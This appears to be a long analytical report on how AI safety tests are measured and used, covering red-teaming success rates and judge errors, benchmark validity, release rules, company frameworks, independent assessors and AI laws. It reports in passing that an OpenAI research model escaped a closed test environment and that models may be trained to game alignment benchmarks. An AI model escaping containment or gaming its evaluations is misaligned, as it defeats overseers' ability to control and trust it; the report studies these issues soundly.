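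A developer can avoid the ambiguity by publishing both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did, as Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* does. In areas including cybersecurity and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent automated search could still find one that worked. A reader who saw only the success rate for individual attempts would think the model much harder to break than it is.

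The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large published comparison, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibits, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden, but didn't ask it to do so. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety. Comparing rates between kinds of harm is also risky, because one category may contain much harder requests than another.

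Finally, somebody or something has to judge each response, usually another AI model. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, the expected measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a)

Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model, the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so anyone who checked only its overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second model was less safe.

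In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the models' order. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap for one type of attack, which succeeded 96.0% of the time under one judge and 2.7% under another. The first judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English.

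The lower number is not necessarily the right one. For another attack, a third judge found no successes, while the stricter of the first two found a success rate of 37.3%. Without human labels for the individual responses, nobody can tell which judge made the mistakes. The experiment was also small, with 50 requests and three open models of modest size, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The smaller differences need a significance test, though the 93-point difference hardly does.

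### What the tests are supposed to measure

Matching the attempts, requests and judges makes two scores comparable but does not ensure that they measure safety. A test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "safety" and "harmlessness" are no easier to observe.

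Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the designers of AI benchmarks make sure their tests measure what they are meant to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them by keyword to 2,189, and used a language model and then human readers to pick out 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

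Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Most of the 445 benchmarks behind these figures measured abilities such as reasoning or programming. Only about 36 (8.1%) were about alignment, though the figures are often quoted against safety tests. Bean and colleagues did note that alignment benchmarks often try to measure contested properties, such as harmlessness. They left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, and two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review is good evidence of careless habits in the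 field but weaker evidence about any particular safety test.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 of them, or 81%, tested only for known risks with prepared prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and just two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. A fixed list of questions can hardly test for something its writers had not thought of, so the 81% figure is less damning than it sounds. The narrow coverage becomes a problem when a developer treats a good score as evidence about risks in general, and only 72 of the benchmarks came with a statement of what they left out.

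Yu and colleagues' complaint about scoring is more serious. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was the share of responses that passed or failed, so a rude joke and instructions for a weapon could count equally. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

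They propose using safety engineers' definition of risk, which is the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. They calculate likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

| Type of request | Refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
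|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from their formula, and sexual content should have the larger one. Their main point holds with the corrected numbers. The refusal rates are all between 80% and 98%, but the number of requests that get through differs by a factor of about 800.

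Those numbers still leave out severity. Sexual content would be the greater risk unless a failure on self-harm were at least 800 times as serious, so the ranking depends almost entirely on a severity weight that somebody has to choose. Yu and colleagues also estimated what GPT-4 Turbo's failures on copyright requests might cost a medium-sized platform. They assumed a failure rate of 0.6%, relevant attacks in 1% of 3.6 million queries a year, legal consequences for 0.2% of failures and damages of $31,591 per case, which gives about $14,000 a year. With damages of about $2.9 million, the high end of their range, the estimate rises to $1.25 million.

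Weighting by use also changes what the score measures. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They estimated that, in conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol carried about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. For each model, 12.5% of responses fell below their standard. The OpenAI model's total was higher because it had about 20 times as many of these conversations, and its potential harm per conversation was lower. A public-health official might want the total, but a parent choosing between the two models would want the figure per conversation.

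The method suits harms that arise often in ordinary use, where developers can look up how common a request is. It is less useful against deliberate attacks, as are test prompts drawn from past conversations. For a rare catastrophe, the method requires multiplying severity by likelihood, but nobody can agree on the severity, and the likelihood is too small for any benchmark to measure.

Several studies from 2026 tested whether particular safety benchmarks measure a single thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for one of the simplest candidates, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, in results from the HarmBench benchmark. Several separate tendencies predicted responses held back from the analysis far better than a single tendency did. A model can therefore be good at refusing some kinds of harmful request and poor at refusing others, and a single average hides the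 difference.

Scoring rules can reward answers that involve no judgement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. R-Judge and two other agent benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so this alone does not make any of them invalid, but a developer's choice of the safest model could depend on which benchmark they used.

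### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of testing can answer that a poor measure may still find faults worth fixing. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exempt from their criticism red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a model can misbehave in a certain way. A developer who finds and repairs such a fault has improved the model, however many attempts it took to find. But a test that finds no faults means little until the tester has said what would have counted as harmful and how hard anyone tried to elicit it.

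The defence also assumes that somebody fixes the weaknesses that tests find. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to reported weaknesses were mostly muted. In one exception, researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data. They notified OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI changed the system only after they published.

Another reply is that companies use their tests in ways their public reports do not show. This is plausible, and it limits what critics can infer from thin reporting. A developer may know exactly how many attempts it allowed and how often its judge was wrong. But outsiders cannot credit work they have not seen, so the reply supports using tests inside a company but does not make published results better evidence. Feffer and colleagues also question internal use. A company's own red team may never recommend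 blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team might recommend it but usually cannot enforce it.

The critics' remedies suggest that the tests are worth saving. Feffer and colleagues list questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring and report the judge's errors for each model. Most of this is better planning and reporting. Testers can also correct some errors afterwards. In the earlier example with two equally vulnerable models, a tester who knew the judge's error rates could subtract the false alarm rate from the measured rate and divide by t − f. This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second, both of which equal the true rate of 50%.

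To do this, the tester needs a sample of responses from each model that people have labelled by hand. Correcting for different numbers of attempts requires detailed records of every attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not good enough. Better reporting cannot fix a test of an undefined property, since a developer could describe its model's refusal rate perfectly and still leave open whether refusing is the same as being safe.

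Governments have begun to adopt these remedies, mainly for tests of ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators check construct validity, and repeats parts of Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But the guidance does not cover red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task, all of which matter to a claim that a model is safe. The US draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is also limited to automated benchmarks.

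The criticism with the strongest support concerns comparing test scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reported in November 2026 that scores on five safety benchmarks depended on how the researchers ran and judged the tests, so they were not fixed properties of a model. A developer that reports a lower attack success rate has shown an improvement only if the goals, the attempts and the judge's errors were comparable before and after.

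The objection that nobody has defined safety applies to some harms but not others. The same study found that construct validity was adequate for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for those that depend on values or context. A score for a well-defined harm can therefore be good evidence about that harm, but an average over many categories is poor evidence of overall safety. Even a valid score does not show how a model will behave in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones.

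Whether a red-teaming exercise is theater depends on what its organisers are prepared to do with the result. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to decide what level of risk is acceptable before testing starts. They also ask who is responsible for fixing the problems testers find. A company that has answered neither question can publish any result and release the model anyway.

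## Should test results bind the decision to release or only inform it?

Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to decide before a red-teaming exercise what they would do about a bad result. Under a binding rule, that decision is already made, and a model that fails a stated test stays unreleased until its developer fixes the problem or adds a safeguard. If results only inform the decision, someone weighs them against other considerations and may release the model anyway. The dispute is over how to treat failures and who decides that a model has failed, since hardly anyone thinks that a pass should oblige a company to release a model.

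### The case for binding rules

Companies have a financial incentive to release their models. In September 2026, after OpenAI cancelled a release over poor alignment results, Jackson (2026) argued in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company had probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and the cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. Jackson also expected Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were further behind, to have an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns, and one company's restraint does not protect the public if its competitors release unsafe models.

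OpenAI concedes part of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and asked Congress for mandatory requirements.

Developers also set thresholds for their own models and judge whether the models have crossed them. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from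 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This need not involve bad faith. An estimate of 1.97 can honestly be described as "below two" or "about two", and the company chose the more comfortable of these. A rule written in advance and applied by an outsider would remove that choice.

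Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for such outsiders in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Other industries let independent auditors see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm without being released. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

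Brundage and colleagues grade audits into AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. Until they are, a binding rule would rest on evidence that a determined company could distort. Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in the idea, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

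Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, which would take the decision away from the company without tying it to a particular score. Brundage and colleagues prefer not to depend entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise. They would have auditors verify companies' claims, and some of the pressure to act on the findings would come from insurers and public purchasers. For example, a government department could refuse to buy unaudited models, which would give developers a reason to get an audit without forbidding release.

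### The case for leaving room for judgement

A fixed pass mark would often block acceptable models. In Kaur's main example, an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. The acceptable model has only about a 7% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, so a rule that required a perfect score would hold back about 93% of acceptable models. Errors in judging the answers would add to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that automated judges can disagree widely about the same attack, so a model might pass under one judge and fail under another.

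Holding back an acceptable model also delays its benefits. Lehane expects advanced AI to speed up the development of medicines and to help defenders repair critical systems before attackers can exploit them. The second benefit complicates a binding rule, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. It would get the same high score on a capability test whether the developer planned to offer it to everyone or only to the people who maintain hospital networks.

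Companies would also train their models to pass. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. At the harm rates above, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. Suppose training to the test let half of the unsafe models and half of the acceptable ones pass however they behaved elsewhere. The pass rates would become 50% and 54%, and the ratio would rise to about 0.94, so a clean result would be almost no evidence.

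Evaluators can reduce this danger by hiding their prompts from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. But a developer can still guess what kind of prompt to expect, and it learns something each time it submits a model and hears whether the model passed.

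Someone has to be accountable for the decision to release. An executive who can point to a passing score has less reason to ask what the test missed, and a rule covers only the harms that people anticipated when they wrote it. If staff notice an alarming problem that no test covers, a person with the authority to stop the release is more useful than test thresholds.

Cotra doubts that anyone could yet write good thresholds for loss of human control over AI, one of the most serious risks. There are no settled methods for measuring it, and companies rarely make structured claims about it that an outsider could verify or refute, so it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". This is a reason not to set rules prematurely, but it hardly justifies trusting companies, since Cotra also holds that safety standards cannot develop while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgement.

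A review from May 2026 gives some support to both sides. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish this. A model that the reviewers thought safe in this respect would therefore have failed under a rule that counted only the written evidence. But the company had also published a conclusion that its own report did not support, and readers without METR's knowledge could not tell that the conclusion was sound.

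### How much evidence is enough

Even people who agree about the evidence can reasonably disagree about the release, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Suppose that after a test the chance that the model is unsafe is P. Let the needless delay of an acceptable model cost 1 unit, and let the release of an unsafe one cost L units. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of P × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − P. Releasing is the cheaper choice if

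P × L < 1 − P, or P/(1 − P) < 1/L

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the odds that the model is unsafe. It equals the odds before the test, or prior odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The condition for release is therefore

likelihood ratio < 1/(L × prior odds)

Two people might both think a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, which makes the prior odds 1. If both see the clean result on 520 prompts, with its ratio of 0.07, they will agree that the chance of the model being unsafe is now about 7%. One thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 10 times as bad as a needless delay. This person needs a ratio below 0.1, will tolerate a chance of up to 9%, and should release the model. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, needs a ratio below 0.01, will tolerate a chance of only 1%, and should wait.

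The starting estimate matters just as much. The table shows the highest ratio that would justify release and what someone should do after the clean result.

| Chance that the model is unsafe, before the test | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1: release | 0.01: wait | 0.001: wait |
| 10% | 0.9: release | 0.09: release | 0.009: wait |
| 1% | 9.9: release | 0.99: release | 0.099: release |

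A threshold above 1, as in the bottom left-hand cell, means that this person would release the model without any test.

A pass mark still depends on these judgements, and it applies one set of them to everyone. A rule that allows release after 520 harmless answers suits someone who starts from even odds and puts L at up to about 14. Someone who starts from the same odds but puts L at 15 should object to the rule, but would have no test result to cite in support.

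The same formula shows when a test is worth running. Someone with L at 10 would release an untested model if they thought the chance that it was unsafe was below 9%. For a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts raises that limit to 58%, so it can change such a person's decision if their starting estimate is between 9% and 58%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, where the ratio is 0.77, it raises the limit only to 11.5%. Few people will have a starting estimate between 9% and 11.5%, so the result will rarely change a decision.

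For rare harms, the number of clean answers needed depends much more on the harm rate than on L. Someone who starts from even odds and sets L at 10 needs 458 clean answers if the harm rate is 1%. Raising L to a million increases that only to about 2,700, because the strength of the evidence multiplies with each answer. With the same L and a harm rate of 0.01%, the test needs about 276,000 clean answers, far more than Kaur considers practical. These figures assume independent answers and realistic prompts.

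The incentive argument also fits the formula. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much damage as a needless delay, but the developer would bear all the loss from the delay and only a tenth of the damage from the release. The developer's own L is then 10. After the clean result, it would soundly conclude that it should release the model, while a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would wait. Better tests can narrow this disagreement only by making the evidence strong enough to satisfy both. Liability for the damage would reduce it directly by raising the developer's L.

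Committing in advance also keeps a developer from choosing a convenient L after seeing the result. Without that commitment, nobody else could tell whether an L of 13 was the original value or had been lowered from 15.

A binding rule need not demand perfection, which answers part of the complaint about acceptable models. The formula for one failure extends to any number, k:

(1/r)^k × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − k)

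In this formula, n is the number of prompts, p is the harm rate of an unsafe model, and r is an acceptable model's harm rate as a fraction of p. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite that Kaur examined, someone with even prior odds and L at 10 could accept up to 11 failures. About 64% of acceptable models and about 1% of unsafe ones would pass. If the rule instead required a perfect score on 520 prompts, only 7% of acceptable models would pass. The longer test costs more to run, but the rule then delays far fewer acceptable models.

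The decision model allows only release or delay, whereas developers have other options. If a company first offers an AI model only to vetted users, an unsafe model can do less damage, so L is lower and weaker evidence may be enough. OpenAI has such restricted-access programmes for cyber defence and for the life sciences. The formula also treats L as a known number. A company could roughly estimate L for ordinary harms, but people disagree by orders of magnitude about its value for a catastrophe, and a red team has no special authority to settle that disagreement.

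### Who can stop a release inside the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids certain releases but lets the company decide when the prohibition applies. The company may not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards during development. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, so that group cannot stop a release by itself, even though it knows the most about the test results. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

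OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives more detail on how the company reaches a verdict. The company first runs automated evaluations with performance levels fixed in advance. If a model reaches one of those levels, staff look at further evidence, such as expert red teaming and outside evaluations, and make a "holistic judgment" on all of it. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless further safeguards bring the risk down.

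The framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the company has not given a value for L in the formula or said how probable such an incident must be before the risk becomes unacceptable, so outsiders cannot check a particular decision against the rule.

Some of the provisions are cautious. OpenAI treats test scores as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. But help from outside experts is optional, and for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before it, so there is no test result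 that could block release on those grounds.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. There is a case for this exception, because withholding a dangerous ability may prevent little harm once it is freely available elsewhere. But the exception also makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful rival, which is the competitive pressure that Jackson fears.

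OpenAI added reviews between stages after one of its research models escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves from sealed research to staff use, and another before public release. Before staff use it, testers check whether it tries to get round security restrictions, and replay records of real programming work to see how it behaves. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or call off the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's committee oversees the process.

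OpenAI has written a much firmer rule for training than for release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the company's guidelines for safety cases. The training team writes an argument that continuing a run is safe. Someone from another team then writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

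The automatic pause is the simplest kind of binding rule, because it takes effect without anyone having to agree that the alert was serious. The individual veto leaves room for judgement but favours caution, since one doubtful reviewer can use it. Both were still being introduced when 卜 described them. OpenAI could extend the veto to releases, where its leaders can currently overrule the advisory group.

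Anthropic has moved away from fixed commitments. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or release more capable models unless specified safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that relies more on regular published risk reports, in which it argues that the risks are acceptable. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition has the same drawback as OpenAI's exception for rivals. A company that believes it is behind has no duty to stop, and several companies could believe that at once.

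Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued, it might leave AI development to less careful companies. This supports binding every developer, and gives little support to leaving each company to its own judgement. It also helps explain why companies that have loosened their own promises ask for legislation.

These frameworks are hard to compare because they promise different things in different terms. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what 12 of them commit companies to do. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken from other high-risk industries, that cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. These commitments matter more now because, as they point out, new laws increasingly treat company frameworks as a way to hold developers to account.

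### What outside assessors can do

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have company computers and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's risk assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that the company cannot veto them.

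Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, among other qualities, and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

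Although there is no veto, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review of the August risk report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows. The review assessed models as they stood on 15 July but appeared on 5 November, so it could inform the public about the company's earlier judgement but not affect it.

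Assessors who depend on a company's cooperation have reasons to be gentle. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with several companies. METR offered the companies a "silent exit" and challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. These concessions probably helped persuade the companies to take part, but they also make the lack of a complaint in the report weaker evidence than it would be from an inspector the companies could not refuse.

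OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors is similar. Each works on site within an agreed scope, and OpenAI has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing a cooling-off period. The assessors publish their own findings, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But if the delay lasts until after a release, the report comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

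Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. METR itself said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

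Gyges is right that assessors have no authority to stop a release, but a company still has some reason to take their published criticism seriously. When METR published its view that Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold, anyone who had relied on the company's verdict had a reason to doubt it. People would also notice if the company removed its evaluators after a critical report. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

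### What the laws require

US state laws have given some of the companies' promises legal force. The table lists the main duties in three of these laws and in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The three state laws are aimed mainly at developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
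| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Set acceptable levels of risk in advance; release a model only if its risks are acceptable |

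None of the three state laws sets a score that a model has to reach. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales. What the state can enforce therefore depends largely on the framework's wording. A developer that promises to withhold any model that fails a named test has to do so. If it promises only a holistic judgement, California would probably have to show that the developer never made that judgement or that it misled the public.

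Making promises legally binding may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer ones. OpenAI now has two frameworks, and it names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that meets California's requirement. The *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The state might find it harder to act if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI can also revise the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though it commits to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

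New York came closer to binding the release decision. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million.

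Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. According to MINT Research, large developers will have to commission third-party compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, had the right people review them and followed its framework. Like any security audit, it is only as good as the requirements it checks, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit would still catch a company that ignored its own rules. At present, such violations may come to light only through a leak or a whistleblower.

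The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, assess each model against it and report to the European Commission's AI Office. They promise not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable by that standard. The company again chooses the standard, but the Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

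The US federal government has less formal power over releases but has already used it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

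Jackson wanted governments to be able to decide, and to some extent this one can. But the administration has published no standard that a model must meet, and in early November 2026 it was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers cannot know in advance which results would lead to a ban, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because of its test results or for some other reason. Moving the decision to a government removes the developer's conflict of interest, but it doesn't by itself tie the decision to the evidence.

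### New York City's bias audits

New York City already takes the informing approach to bias tests. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

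The main result is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 men and 66 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

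Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, confirms that employers need not take any particular action because of the results. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and the tool in the example would fall short of that by six women. Its owner could publish the 0.73 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though the published figure might help a rejected candidate sue under other laws.

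A pass mark of 0.8 would have been a crude rule. Selection rates of 60% and 80% give a ratio of 0.75, and so do rates of 3% and 4%, although the gap is 20 percentage points in the first case and one point in the second. With 100 applicants in each group, a one-point gap would be a single person. The ratio also does not account for qualifications, so it cannot show whether the tool treated two equally suitable candidates differently. These are good reasons to have someone interpret the ratio, but that person can do so only if they are shown it.

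Few employers publish an audit report. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which employers judge for themselves. Wright and colleagues called the outcome "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

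Employers have an incentive to decide that they are exempt. Publishing a poor ratio exposes them to discrimination claims, whereas the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

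## Do bias benchmark scores predict how a model treats people?

New York's bias audits count the people a hiring tool selects. A developer about to release a general-purpose AI model has no applicants to count, so it reports how the model answers questions about invented people. Those answers are useful evidence for a release decision if models that score well also treat real people fairly, which researchers have so far tested only indirectly.

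### How the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering works

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built *BBQ*, a set of 58,492 questions, from 325 handwritten templates. The questions cover nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability, and some combinations of these categories. Each template targets one stereotype with a documented record of harm, such as the belief that girls are bad at maths.

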